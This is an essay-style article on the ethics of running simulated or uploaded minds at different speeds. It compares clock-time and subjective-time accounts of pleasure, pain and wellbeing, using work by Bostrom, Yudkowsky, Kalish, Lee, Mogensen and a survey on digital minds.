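# How running a simulated mind faster or slower affects its wellbeing

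## Running a simulated mind faster or slower

Wellbeing is what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Most accounts of wellbeing give some role to time, since a long pain seems worse than a short pain of the same intensity. For humans, it rarely matters how that time is measured, because human brains all run at roughly the same speed. But the operators of a simulated mind could speed it up or slow it down, so that the same stretch of conscious life took an hour on one run and decades on another. It is unclear which kinds of wellbeing this would change. Speed might affect pleasure and pain differently from other things people value, such as satisfying their desires, achievement, knowledge and friendship, and it might affect each of those differently too.

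Discussions usually start from an example in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They imagine an "upload", a mind copied from a brain onto a digital computer. Technicians scan the brain in fine detail, work out how its neurons connect, add a theory of what each type of neuron and synapse computes, and run the resulting program. Suppose the upload is conscious, runs 1,000 times faster than the original brain, and sees the outside world through a video camera. The world will then look 1,000 times slower to it, and it will experience about 17 minutes for each second on the clock. If somebody drops a coffee mug from a height of one metre, the mug lands in roughly 0.45 seconds, which gives the upload seven and a half minutes to read its newspaper and some emails while the mug falls.

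Suppose the upload commits a crime and a court sentences it to four years in prison. Four calendar years would be 4,000 years of subjective time for the prisoner, while four subjective years would pass in 35 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask about a fast AI and a human who are both in pain. If a doctor arrives one minute late, the human suffers for an extra minute and an AI running at the upload's speed suffers for nearly 17 extra hours of subjective time, which raises the question of whether the doctor should see the AI first.

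A 1,000-fold speedup is modest for this literature. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres per second, a tiny fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it should be physically possible to run a human mind a million times faster than a brain does. A year of thought would then take 31 seconds.

### Clock time and subjective time

Clock time is the time that a clock travelling with the mind or its hardware would measure. Many writers call it objective time. Subjective time is the amount of processing a mind has done, measured by how long the same processing would take in a baseline run. For an upload, the natural baseline is the brain it came from. The speed factor, *k*, is how many times faster than the baseline the mind runs, so one clock hour contains *k* subjective hours. The upload in the example has a *k* of 1,000, and an upload running at half speed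 has a *k* of one half. For a mind with no biological original, the choice of baseline is somewhat arbitrary, but the relative speed of two runs of that mind doesn't depend on it.

The two main positions are the clock-time view, on which an experience's contribution to wellbeing grows with its clock duration, and the subjective-time view, on which it grows with subjective duration. Bostrom and Yudkowsky favour the subjective-time view. Under their "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time", when the duration of an experience matters in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They acknowledge that they do not argue for this principle.

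Subjective time in this sense is a fact about processing, and a subject can be wrong about it, just as people can think it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two. A stimulant can make someone's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that the drug does much to the speed of the brain's basic operations. More likely, it makes the brain jump from thought to thought, so each thought gets a smaller share of the same amount of subjective time. In a sped-up upload, by contrast, every underlying operation runs faster.

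There is good reason to ignore a subject's estimate of how long an experience lasted when assessing her wellbeing. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen describes someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, during the pain and forever after, that it lasted no more than five. She is surely no better off for the mistake. Mogensen calls this kind of belief judged duration and distinguishes it from felt duration, which is how long the experience feels while she is having it. It is hard to say what felt duration consists in, and it may not simply follow a mind's speed. A fast mind need not feel that time is dragging, because, as Mogensen points out, time will presumably seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to a mind perceiving the world in its own normal way.

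Clock time has its own difficulty, because special relativity implies that observers in relative motion can disagree about how much time separates two events. A contributor to *Sentience and clock speed*, a forum discussion that Tomasik began in 2011, concluded that totals of wellbeing in clock time would therefore depend on one's point of reference. Mogensen answers with proper time, the time an ideal clock would record if it travelled with the sufferer. All observers agree on that figure, so each pain has a single clock duration. An astronaut on a very fast ship therefore does not count as a slowed mind, because the astronaut's watch and brain slow together as seen from Earth, and *k* stays at 1.

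### What the thought experiment assumes

The upload example assumes that the simulation is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that simulation. It also assumes that all the processes that matter to its experience can speed up or slow down together.

Many people who accept the assumption about consciousness do so because they accept computational functionalism, the view that a system's computational organisation determines whether it is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this view in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), partly because of how computation relates to time. He argues that only the sequence of steps matters in a computation, so it would be the same computation whether a microsecond or a million years passed between steps. Living systems have to work continuously against decay, so brain processes are tied to physical time in a way that algorithms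 are not. Seth adds that experience seems to flow, whereas a computation moves from state to state. If he is right, an upload on an ordinary digital computer probably feels nothing at any speed, so it has no pleasure or pain for a change of speed to affect.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends the possibility that a simulation could be conscious. It accepts that simulating a thing does not automatically create an instance of it. A film of a brain is not conscious, and neither is a lookup table that an observer chooses to interpret as a mind. Both lack the internal causal organisation on which, in the paper's theory, consciousness depends. If a machine did have that organisation, being made of different material would not by itself be a reason to deny that it was conscious. The paper leaves open whether any particular upload would meet this condition.

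An intermediate position is also possible. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify fourteen challenges to computational functionalism and to digital consciousness, including the idea that physical time constrains conscious experience. They note that a computational theory of mind could include timing requirements. Standard definitions of an algorithm leave timing out, so this would depart from the letter of computational functionalism, though arguably not from its spirit. On such a theory, an upload might be conscious at ten times normal speed and unconscious at one step per century. The question of how speed affects wellbeing would then arise only at speeds where the upload was conscious. For this reason, it seems wise to put less weight on intuitions about the most extreme values of *k*.

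In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, Kalish argues that if the upload is conscious, its experience must change pace when the program does. On this view, it makes no sense to suppose that the program could run at half speed while the stream of experience carried on as before. The argument rests on what Kalish calls the "modest functionalist claim", that a mind deals with its surroundings through functional processes. A stimulus produces a reaction in the brain, and a conscious reaction goes with it. Similarly, a conscious decision goes with the process that moves the body. The claim rules out a mind that only passively observes what the brain does.

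As an invented example, suppose a conversation takes up minutes 10 to 20 of a simulation at normal speed. At half speed, the processes that hear the other person and compose replies run from minute 20 to minute 40. If experience kept its old pace, the subject would experience the whole conversation between minutes 10 and 20, before the other person had said a word. At double speed, the processes would run from minute 5 to minute 10, and the subject would have answered every remark before experiencing any of them. Kalish compares this mismatch to jet lag and considers it absurd. So experience has to speed up and slow down with the functions it accompanies.

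This argument seems good, but it shows only when the experiences happen and how much clock time they take up. An hour of experience at the baseline takes 1/*k* hours at speed *k*. A defender of the clock-time view can accept every step and still hold that a pain that takes up half as much clock time is half as bad.

Kalish thinks the other assumption, that everything relevant can change speed together, is open to a more serious objection. Some process that grounds our experience of time might have a fixed rate. Kalish offers two replies. The first is that it is hard to picture a part of the mind that is crucial to something like holding a conversation but cannot change its pace, unless one posits it just to block the thought experiment. The second is that the most plausible physical limits, such as the speed of light, only limit how fast a process can go. They don't prevent a mind from running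 slowly, and a slower mind is enough to show that clock time and subjective time can differ. The first reply carries less weight because what is easy to picture is not the strongest evidence about how minds work. Still, it seems to be up to those who believe in a fixed-rate process to say what it might be.

Someone who thinks that no machine could be conscious can accept nearly all of this, because the thought experiment does not need a machine. Kalish suggests imagining a warlock who casts a slow-motion spell on an ordinary living brain. In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) gives a more detailed version, in which you choose between two hour-long sessions of pain, measured by the clock, at the same constant intensity. Just before one of them, all the neural processing in your brain doubles in speed. Lee describes that session as subjectively just like two ordinary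 hours of the pain and says that common sense favors choosing the other one, but goes on to doubt whether any intrinsic feature of the two experiences can justify the choice. Real neurons could not speed up like this, so the case is much more fanciful than it looks. But objections to silicon do not apply to it, because the brain is still biological and every process in it speeds up, including the chemistry that keeps the cells alive.

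### Different comparisons between speeds

"Running a mind faster" can describe several situations, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a conclusion about one to another.

How a change of speed affects a simulated mind's wellbeing depends partly on whether its surroundings change speed too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention that an upload might live in a virtual reality or control a robot body in the physical world. In a closed simulation, the surroundings speed up along with the mind. A virtual mug seems to fall at its usual rate, and nobody inside can tell that *k* has changed. In a coupled simulation, the mind deals with an outside world that keeps its own pace. If an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed talks to a human friend, a reply that takes the friend ten seconds to say lasts almost three hours for the upload. Any misery would come from the waiting, which an upload running just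 as fast in a closed simulation would not have to do. A closed simulation need not be lonely either, since it could hold many minds running at the same speed.

Comparisons between simulation speeds also differ in what they hold fixed. Mogensen describes a woman, Simone, whose nervous system contains tiny probes that record all her neural activity from birth. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. Some runs finish in under an hour and others take decades, but on the usual assumptions the same experiences occur in each. If Simone lived for eighty years, a run of exactly one hour has a *k* of about 700,000. This is a replay comparison, in which the content of the mental life stays the same and the clock time varies. Lee's two sessions of pain make a fixed-interval comparison, in which the clock time stays the same and the faster mind lives through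 more.

People's first reactions to replays tend to favour subjective time. In the forum discussion, for instance, Tomasik agreed with another contributor that if a happy experience takes 20 computational steps, running those steps matters equally at any speed. Fixed-interval cases are more complicated, because one has to decide whether the extra processing amounts to extra experience of the kind that counts. Unlike a fixed-interval case, a replay also more or less has to be closed off from the outside world. If Simone's simulation interacted with that world at a new speed, different things would happen to her, and it would no longer be the same life.

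A change of speed can affect a good constitutively or instrumentally. The effect is constitutive if the change in itself alters how much of the good there is, and instrumental if it only makes the good easier or harder to get. For example, a sped-up upload that has to wait three hours for every reply may well stop calling its human friends. This loss of friendship is instrumental, because a patient enough upload could have kept its friends. But if a closed simulation replays two friends' forty years of friendship in an hour, the speed doesn't get in their way. If the friendship is still worth less on the fast run, its value must depend in itself on how long it lasts by the clock outside the simulation. Many practical worries about fast minds are instrumental, and they can be serious, but they don't settle what wellbeing itself consists in.

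### What wellbeing might consist in

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, a division that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces to Derek Parfit's work in 1984. According to hedonism, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, it is getting what one wants, which can differ from feeling as if one has got it. Someone who wants to write a great novel but only hallucinates having written one has not got what they wanted. According to objective-list theories, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person and are not just forms of enjoyment or satisfied desire.

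Speed raises a somewhat different problem for each theory of wellbeing. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured pleasures mainly by their intensity and duration, so a hedonist who follows him has to say whether duration means the time the simulated mind experiences or the time that passes outside it. Duration seems to matter outside hedonism as well. Kalish gives the examples of a love that lasts for decades rather than months, and of a desire that someone has held for years before it comes true. But other goods seem countable. If a person achieves five things in a life, a replay of that life at any speed still contains five achievements, so it is less clear what a change of speed would alter.

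A more familiar objection to simulated lives applies equally at every speed, so it gives no reason to prefer a slow run to a fast one. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives its users whatever experiences they would most value. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just seem to do them. Someone who agrees with Nozick may think that an upload in a virtual world is missing something important.

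The choice of theory also affects how much it matters whether the upload is conscious. *Well-Being* mentions philosophers who hold that only conscious states can be good for anyone, and hedonists are committed to a claim at least as strong. But *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that some experts think an artificial system could have wellbeing without subjective experience. If they are right, one could sensibly ask whether a machine that feels nothing is better or worse off when its desires are fulfilled at 1,000 times the usual speed.

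## Counting pleasure and pain by clock time or by subjective time

Nearly every theory of wellbeing gives some weight to pleasure and pain. How bad a headache is overall depends on how much it hurts at each moment and how much each moment counts. Defenders of the clock-time and subjective-time views can agree about how much it hurts at each moment, but they disagree about how much a moment counts when the mind is running unusually fast or slowly.

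### Two ways of adding up

In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, Kalish writes the two views as integrals, which are sums over a great many very short stretches of time:

Clock-time total = ∫ E(t) dt

Subjective-time total = ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

In both formulas, *t* is clock time, and the sum runs from the start of the experience to its end. E(t) is the intensity of the experience at time *t*, meaning how good or bad it is. *dt* is a very short stretch of clock time, so E(t) *dt* is roughly what that stretch adds to the total.

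The subjective-time formula has one extra factor, T′(t). T(t) is the amount of subjective time that has passed when the clock reads *t*, and T′(t) is the rate at which it grows, which is the speed factor *k* at that moment. For an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed, each clock minute therefore has 1,000 times the usual weight. Kalish also interprets T as a measure of the subject to whom the experiences happen, but the arithmetic is the same without that interpretation.

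If the speed stays constant, the subjective-time total is *k* times the clock-time total. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) express the same idea in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, where they equate the duration of an experience with "wall-clock time × speed of computation". They infer that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. They offer this very tentatively, as one item in a long list of propositions, and give no argument for it. If the speed changes partway through, T′(t) changes with it. A headache that lasts 30 clock minutes at normal speed and another 30 at triple speed takes 60 clock minutes and 30 + 90 = 120 subjective minutes.

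Suppose a headache has a constant intensity of 1 per minute, where a larger total is worse. The table gives the totals for a replay of the same 60 subjective minutes of headache and for a headache that lasts one clock hour.

| Speed (*k*) | Replay: clock-time total | Replay: subjective-time total | Clock hour: clock-time total | Clock hour: subjective-time total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
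| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

On the clock-time view, a headache that fills a clock hour is equally bad at any speed, but the slowest replay is four times as bad as the fastest. On the subjective-time view, all three replays are equally bad, but a clock hour of headache is four times as bad at the fastest speed as at the slowest. Speed therefore matters on both views, but in different comparisons.

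The two views also never agree on the direction of an effect. Depending on the comparison, speeding up a mind in pain is good or neutral on the clock-time view and, respectively, neutral or bad on the subjective-time view. The views agree about everything in the middle row. All humans fall roughly in that row, so our ordinary judgments about long and short pains fit both views equally well.

All of this assumes that the headache hurts just as much at every speed. One could instead hold that a faster mind is in more intense pain at each moment, in proportion to its speed. E(t) would then double whenever *k* doubled, and the plain integral would give the subjective-time totals. Kalish suggests that whether to put the increase into the intensity may be partly an accounting choice. But this would be an odd use of "intensity", because on a replay the subject rates the headache the same out of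 ten at every speed and reaches for the same painkillers. It seems clearer to let E(t) stand for how much the pain hurts, and to argue separately about how much weight each moment should get.

### Why subjective time seems to matter

Lee begins with a choice between one hour of constant pain and two. A busy person might choose one hour to save time, but surely the main reason to choose it is that it involves less pain. The obvious way to measure the amount of pain is to integrate its intensity over clock time. In 1997, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin developed a measure of this kind, called "experienced utility". Researchers ask people how they feel at various points during an experience, instead of relying on their later assessment, and add up the answers over time.

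Lee finds the clock-time measure natural but thinks most people would reject it on reflection. Lee's example is a choice between two painful sessions that each last an hour by the clock, one with the brain running at normal speed and the other at double speed. The clock-time totals are 60 and 60, which makes the sessions equally bad. The subjective-time totals are 60 and 120, which fits the common-sense preference for the session at normal speed. Both sessions take up the same amount of the day, so this preference can't come from wanting to save time for other things. Lee thinks a subjectively shorter pain would still be preferable in that respect even if it lasted considerably longer by the clock, though the lost time might outweigh this.

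People imagining this case can easily change the intensity by accident. Two hours of real pain wear a person down, and the second hour is usually harder to bear than the first, so somebody who pictures the sped-up session as "like two hours" may be picturing a pain that gets worse. The session at normal speed would then also be better by the plain integral, and preferring it would be no evidence against the clock-time view. Testing that view requires imagining a pain that is exactly as bad at the end as at the beginning, with no mounting despair. The intuition is probably somewhat weaker then, though it doesn't seem to go away.

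Another objection is that people may care less about the duration of pain than either integral implies. Kahneman and colleagues found in 1993 that people's later ratings of a pain depend mostly on its worst moment and its ending, and hardly at all on its length. Some people preferred a pain with an extra, milder stretch added to the end over the same pain without it. Lee replies that these preferences violate a principle most people would accept on reflection, that adding something bad to the end of an option cannot improve it. Lee also cites work by Read and Loewenstein, who found that in some choices about future pains, the value people gave to an option varied linearly with duration. This supports adding up pain over time in some form. But every participant in these experiments had a brain running at normal speed, so the results don't show whether to use clock time or subjective time.

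Lee concludes that people should arguably revise their preference for the session at normal speed, but this isn't a defence of the clock-time view, because Lee doesn't think clock duration makes an intrinsic difference to how a pain feels either. Lee worries that there may be no straightforward way to measure amounts of pain at all, which would be a problem for almost every theory of what matters.

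Kalish relies on a more elaborate case, borrowed from an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. In it, you finish what you are reading, and someone lifts a headset off you and asks for a turn. You remember that you are in an arcade and that your whole life so far was a game lasting a few minutes. Everyone around you treats this casually, reasoning that your joy and suffering may have been real but don't matter because they lasted only a few minutes. Kalish expects that you would care a great deal.

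To find out why, Kalish compares three games. In game A, the machine speeds up your brain so that you live through decades in a few minutes. In game B, you play an ordinary game for the same few minutes. Game C is just as short, but the machine starts by giving you false memories of decades. As an invented example, suppose every game takes 15 clock minutes and has an average pleasantness of 1 per minute. Suppose also that game A contains 30 years of life, which makes its speed factor about a million. The clock-time total is 15 for all three games. The subjective-time total is 15 for games B and C, and nearly 16 million for game A.

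Game A seems to matter far more to your wellbeing than the others. If it does matter more than game C, this isn't because of how long it seems in retrospect, since both games would leave you in the same state of mind when the headset came off, with the same memories and the same sense of having lived for decades. Kalish supports this with the case of a surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic and offers a drug that will make you forget the operation. Few people would find that much comfort beforehand, even if they knew there would be no lasting trauma.

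Deception might also distort our reaction, since the player of game A does not know that it is a game. Kalish therefore describes a version in which you know throughout that it is a game, and your family and friends are playing too. You share what seem like decades of love, suffering and difficulty, and then your turn ends. It still seems hard to believe that this added only a few minutes to your life.

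The arcade game has a weakness as evidence about pleasure and pain, though. A life of several decades contains friendships, projects and learning, while a 15-minute game contains very little of these. Someone could hold the clock-time view of pleasure and pain and still think game A matters much more because of these other goods. The multiplayer version makes this problem worse by adding real relationships. A case involving only a sensation would be a better test.

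Kalish gives an example of that kind and reports feeling the intuition most strongly there. Given a choice between one second of agony and half a second of the same agony that contains a million subjective years, Kalish could not choose the half second. The clock-time view implies that the half second is half as bad, which is a serious implication. But the example needs a speed factor of about 60 trillion, and our intuitions about minds like that may not be reliable. Lee's factor of two is a less extreme and fairer test.

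Kalish acknowledges that someone who measures by the clock can accept every moment of joy and suffering the player points to in game A, and assign each the same intensity, yet still disagree with someone who measures by subjective time about how much those moments amount to together. For this reason, Kalish worries that preferring game A might be a subtler version of the mistake of trusting the false memories in game C. But decades of thinking and feeling took place in game A and not in game C, so a preference for game A need not rest on a false belief about the past. It remains unclear whether the extra mental activity adds up to extra pleasure and pain.

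### More time in pain is more pain

The case for the clock-time view is much simpler. An hour-long headache is worse than a five-minute one because, as Kalish argues on the view's behalf, it takes up more moments and each of them is bad. This explanation requires no theory of how minds experience time. On this view, a headache that lasts two hours in a mind run at half speed counts as two hours of pain, because somebody has a headache for that whole time.

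Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a philosophy blog post, spells out the reasoning for counting a longer pain as worse. We could describe five minutes of pain as five successive one-minute pains, or as 300 one-second pains. Described this way, a ten-minute pain is more pain than a five-minute one, and therefore worse.

Vacchablogga thinks this argument fails because more pain is worse only if everything else is equal. The post is about pains during which time seems to pass at different rates, but the reply also works for speed. If a mind at half speed has the ten-minute pain and a mind at normal speed has the five-minute pain, everything else isn't equal, and the two sides disagree about whether the difference in speed matters. One could add that it is just as easy to divide the pains into subjective minutes, in which case each consists of five one-minute pains. Calling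 the ten-minute pain "more pain" assumes that clock minutes are the right unit to count.

This reply seems correct, but it shows only that the argument is inconclusive. Someone can still find it obvious that clock minutes are the right pieces. Mogensen compares two constant pains that are exactly alike at every point, except that one lasts one second and the other lasts two, and thinks the two-second pain has to be worse. A half-speed replay of a constant pain looks a lot like the two-second pain, so the flat subjective-time column for replays is less obvious than it first appears.

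Another argument for subjective time compares duration with intensity. Jason Schukraft, who studied animals' experience of time for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that the same electric shock can hurt one subject more than another. The shock's moral importance depends on how bad it feels, not on its physical strength. Schukraft suggests that if we measure intensity by the subject's experience, we should measure duration that way too.

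Mogensen, in the forum post *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, replies that this analogy compares the wrong things. If you touch a hot stove, the intensity of the burning sensation matters, not the temperature of the stove in itself. Similarly, it matters how long the sensation lasts, not how long your hand was on the stove. But a clock can measure how long the sensation lasts. The analogy would support subjective time only if we could distinguish how intense a sensation is from how intense it seems, and Mogensen doubts that this distinction makes sense. This looks like a good answer to Schukraft, although it leaves open which kind of time is the right measure of the sensation.

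The clock-time view is also easier to apply. The plain integral requires only an experience's intensity and its duration by the clock, while the weighted integral also requires T′(t), which depends on the baseline. For a human and an AI system with no biological original, it is unclear what would make a minute of processing in one equal to a minute in the other. The subjective-time view therefore gives definite answers in fewer cases than one would expect from the formula, though subjective time may still be what matters, since things that matter can be hard to measure.

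### What depends on the choice

For a pain that lasts a given amount of clock time, the clock-time and subjective-time totals differ by a factor of *k*. At the speeds people discuss for digital minds, this factor can easily be larger than every other uncertainty in the calculation. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, a doctor must choose whether to treat a human or a fast AI first when both are in equal pain. The doctor has a thousandfold reason to treat the AI first if subjective time is what counts, but no such reason if clock time is.

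The choice also affects what the operators of a simulation could do for the minds inside it. Suppose an upload in a closed simulation is about to have ten subjective minutes of agony, at an intensity of 10 per minute, and then 50 minutes of mild discomfort, at an intensity of 1. At normal speed the total is 100 + 50 = 150 on both views. If the operators run the agony at ten times normal speed, it takes one clock minute, and the clock-time total falls to 10 + 50 = 60. On the clock-time view this greatly benefits the upload, even though the upload will never notice it, while on the subjective-time view the total is still 150 and there is no benefit.

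Mogensen concludes that we should put significantly less weight on the welfare of fast digital minds, and that this could greatly reduce estimates of how much they will contribute to total future welfare. The same reasoning applies to animals that seem to perceive faster than we do. Schukraft reported a 70% credence that morally relevant differences in the rate of subjective experience exist across the animal kingdom. Mogensen favours a credence between 10% and 30%, though without much confidence in that figure.

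Even a low credence in the subjective-time view can give the experiences of very fast minds much more weight. Suppose someone gives that view a 10% chance of being right and the clock-time view 90%, and weights each by its probability. A clock hour of pain for a mind running at 1,000 times normal speed then counts for 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101 times as much as an hour of equally intense pain for a human. This way of handling moral uncertainty is controversial, and the calculation assumes that an hour at normal speed has the same moral weight on both views. But it suggests that one would need very strong doubts about the subjective-time view to safely ignore speed.

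Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Subjective speed is one of nine ways they list in which this might happen. Because hardware is much faster than neurons, they think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think thousands, and perhaps millions, of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. If a mind can fit thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, they say, subjective time seems to be the correct measure of how much it gains from living longer.

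Shulman and Bostrom cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky for this claim, but that paper states the principle without arguing for it. Mogensen observes that Shulman and Bostrom are relying on an intuition about felt duration. They write about subjective years, which could also refer to the amount of processing, as they define duration in their later list of propositions. Either way, this step of the argument depends on the subjective-time view.

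Speed especially interests Shulman and Bostrom because a digital mind could buy it. Running twice as fast takes roughly twice as much hardware, until the speed approaches the limits of the technology and further increases become more expensive. A rich digital mind could therefore keep buying subjective years at a fairly steady price, which humans can't do. The extra years would also go to somebody who already exists, which matters to people who think morality is about benefiting existing people and not about creating additional happy ones.

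On the clock-time view, paying to run a mind faster adds no pleasure, so the money would be better spent on running more minds, and running them slowly would be better still. Suppose a computer can run either one upload at normal speed or 1,000 uploads at a thousandth of normal speed, and that each enjoys a constant pleasure of 1 per minute. In one clock hour, the single upload has 60 units of pleasure on both views. The slow uploads together have 60,000 on the clock-time view, even though each has lived through only 3.6 seconds. Storage costs would limit this, because every mind takes up memory however slowly it runs, and a defender of the clock-time view could deny that such slow minds would be conscious. But if they would be, it seems implausible that slowing everybody down is such an easy way to make the world better.

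If the clock-time view is right, most of the argument for super-beneficiaries probably still holds, because Shulman and Bostrom list many routes so that their conclusion does not depend on any one of them. Digital minds could still be cheap to copy and keep alive, and designers could still give them more intense pleasures than humans can feel. Claims about individuals would be weakened most, because without a benefit from speed it is harder to see how a single humanlike upload could gain thousands of times as much from a year as a human does, unless its pleasures were much more intense.

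For the 2025 survey *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 people with relevant expertise to forecast how long after the creation of the first digital mind the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of various numbers of humans. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were one year to match 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. The averages were far higher, at about 89 years for a billion humans and 498 for a trillion, even without those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

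The heading "Speed" above these forecasts refers to how quickly welfare capacity would grow, not to how fast the minds would run. The survey defines welfare capacity as a mind's capacity to benefit or suffer harm in a way that is inherently morally significant. This definition doesn't mention processing speed or specify whether to count benefits per clock hour or per subjective hour, so participants had to decide for themselves. One reason they gave for expecting rapid growth was that a digital mind could have many more experiences than a human in the same objective time. One possible constraint they raised was that welfare might scale with objective duration, in which case having more experiences in that time would not give digital minds a higher welfare capacity.

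One calculation in the survey assumes that a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, which it puts at 10<sup>15</sup> basic arithmetic operations per second. A trillion digital minds would then need 10<sup>27</sup> operations per second, but the same hardware could instead run a billion minds at 1,000 times normal speed. In a year, those billion minds would have as much pleasure or pain as a trillion humans at the same intensity if it is counted by subjective time, but only as much as a billion humans if it is counted by clock time. In the median forecast, digital minds reach the trillion-human level five years after the billion-human level.

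Caviola and Saad also asked participants what share of total digital welfare would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Caviola and Saad mention fast processing as one way for a mind to pass this threshold. If the subjective-time view is right and welfare capacity means capacity per clock hour, any humanlike upload running at slightly more than 1,000 times normal speed would pass it with no change to its design. The low forecasts are weak evidence that participants rejected that view, because many doubted that such minds would exist so soon or that anyone would have a commercial reason to build them.

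## Whether the same life replayed at another speed is equally good

The subjective-time view gets much of its appeal from replays, because nothing inside the mind changes from one run to the next. In Mogensen's case of Simone, people replay her recorded life at different speeds by changing only the hardware's clock speed, so every run goes through the same computations, whether it takes less than an hour or several decades. If consciousness doesn't depend on what a mind is made of, each run creates a new person, a copy of Simone who has all of her experiences.

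Many people find it natural to think that Simone and all her copies are equally well off, at least as far as their feelings go. But the clock-time view implies that if Simone's life felt good on average, a copy who lives the same eighty years in an hour has only about one 700,000th of the pleasure. Yet the copy has just as many birthdays, and each one feels just as good while it is happening.

Mogensen sets out the argument that people draw from this case as an inference to the best explanation, with two steps:

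1. The equal-value claim: the "phenomenal component" of lifetime welfare, which depends only on a person's conscious states, is the same for Simone and all her copies.
2. The explanation: these lives are equally good because, in assessing welfare, we should measure pleasures and pains by their subjective duration.

Mogensen uses "subjective duration" to mean felt duration, and the total is the same in every run because all the runs feel exactly alike. Clock duration varies enormously between runs, so it seems unable to explain why the lives are equally good.

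Mogensen attacks the equal-value claim but grants that the explanation is plausible if the claim is true. That concession may be too generous, because a replay keeps many things fixed besides felt duration, such as the number of processing steps and the number of pleasant and unpleasant events. Someone could hold that one of these, rather than felt duration, determines how much pleasure a life contains. So replays could show at most that clock time is the wrong measure, not which of the fixed quantities is the right one.

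### Experiences that feel the same

One reason to believe the equal-value claim is that the people in the simulations can't tell how fast they are running. Vacchablogga gives a simple argument of this kind, based on the principle that an experience's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like, so two experiences that are exactly alike from the inside have the same intrinsic value. Vacchablogga applies this to a five-minute pain and a ten-minute pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast, arguing that the two are alike from the inside because of what it means for time to seem to pass at a certain rate, and are therefore equally bad. The principle is even easier to apply to Simone's copies, since we don't have to suppose that time seems to fly for any of them.

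The argument then depends on whether "what it is like" includes how long the experience lasts. Suppose one person has a steady pain for one second and another has the same steady pain for two. If "what it is like" covers only how the pain feels at each moment, the two pains are the same and the principle implies that they are equally bad, which seems wrong. If it includes duration, the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that this means subjective duration and not clock duration, and the simple version doesn't include one.

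Mogensen tries to make the idea more precise by defining when two experiences are subjectively indistinguishable. Roughly, they are indistinguishable if at no point in either could the subject tell, from her conscious state at that point, that she was having one and not the other. The definition covers every moment because two experiences can seem the same at the end even though one is worse. For example, six minutes of pain is clearly worse than one minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes of pain. In the final minute, nobody could tell which of these they were having, but during the first five minutes it would probably have been easy to tell.

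To apply this test, we must decide which moments of the two experiences to compare. We could start identical clocks at the beginning of each experience and compare the moments at which they show the same time. Simone's life and its one-hour replay then fail the test badly, because after half an hour the copy is having the experiences of a forty-year-old, while Simone was still a newborn. We could instead compare moments that come equally far through the life in subjective time, so that the copy at half an hour is compared with Simone at forty. Every pair then matches. But Mogensen points out that the first method seems to assume that clock time is what matters, and the second seems to assume that it isn't.

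A defender of the equal-value claim might try to avoid choosing between the two kinds of time by using a definition that doesn't depend on either. Two experiences would be indistinguishable if their moments could be paired one-to-one so that the subject couldn't tell the moments in any pair apart. The experiences of Simone's copies would then count as indistinguishable.

Mogensen has a counterexample to this. Imagine a mind that comes into existence, feels a pain of constant intensity for exactly one second, and then stops existing. Its memory goes back only a few milliseconds, just far enough for its experience to seem to take in a very short stretch of time. This means that it never has any sense of how long the pain has been going on. Now imagine the same mind having the same pain for two seconds. We can pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one using the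 function

f(t) = 2t, for *t* between 0 and 1.

Each moment in the one-second pain is paired with the moment twice as far into the two-second pain, so a quarter of a second goes with half a second and the end goes with the end. Time in this example is continuous, so one second contains as many points as two and no moment is left over. Paired moments also feel exactly the same. The two pains are therefore indistinguishable on this proposal, but the longer one is surely worse, since it lasts twice as long. Lee had earlier paired five minutes of uniform pain with fifteen in the same way to argue for a more radical conclusion about whether we can measure amounts of pain at all.

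This seems to be a good counterexample to the principle that indistinguishable experiences are equally good or bad. But its implications for replays are less clear, because a two-second pain could come from running the mind at normal speed for twice as long, or from running it at half speed with no more processing than before. Suppose the mind performs 1,000 processing steps per second at normal speed and the pain has an intensity of 1 per second.

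| Pain | Processing steps | Clock-time total | Subjective-time total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second at normal speed | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Two seconds at normal speed | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Two seconds at half speed | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |

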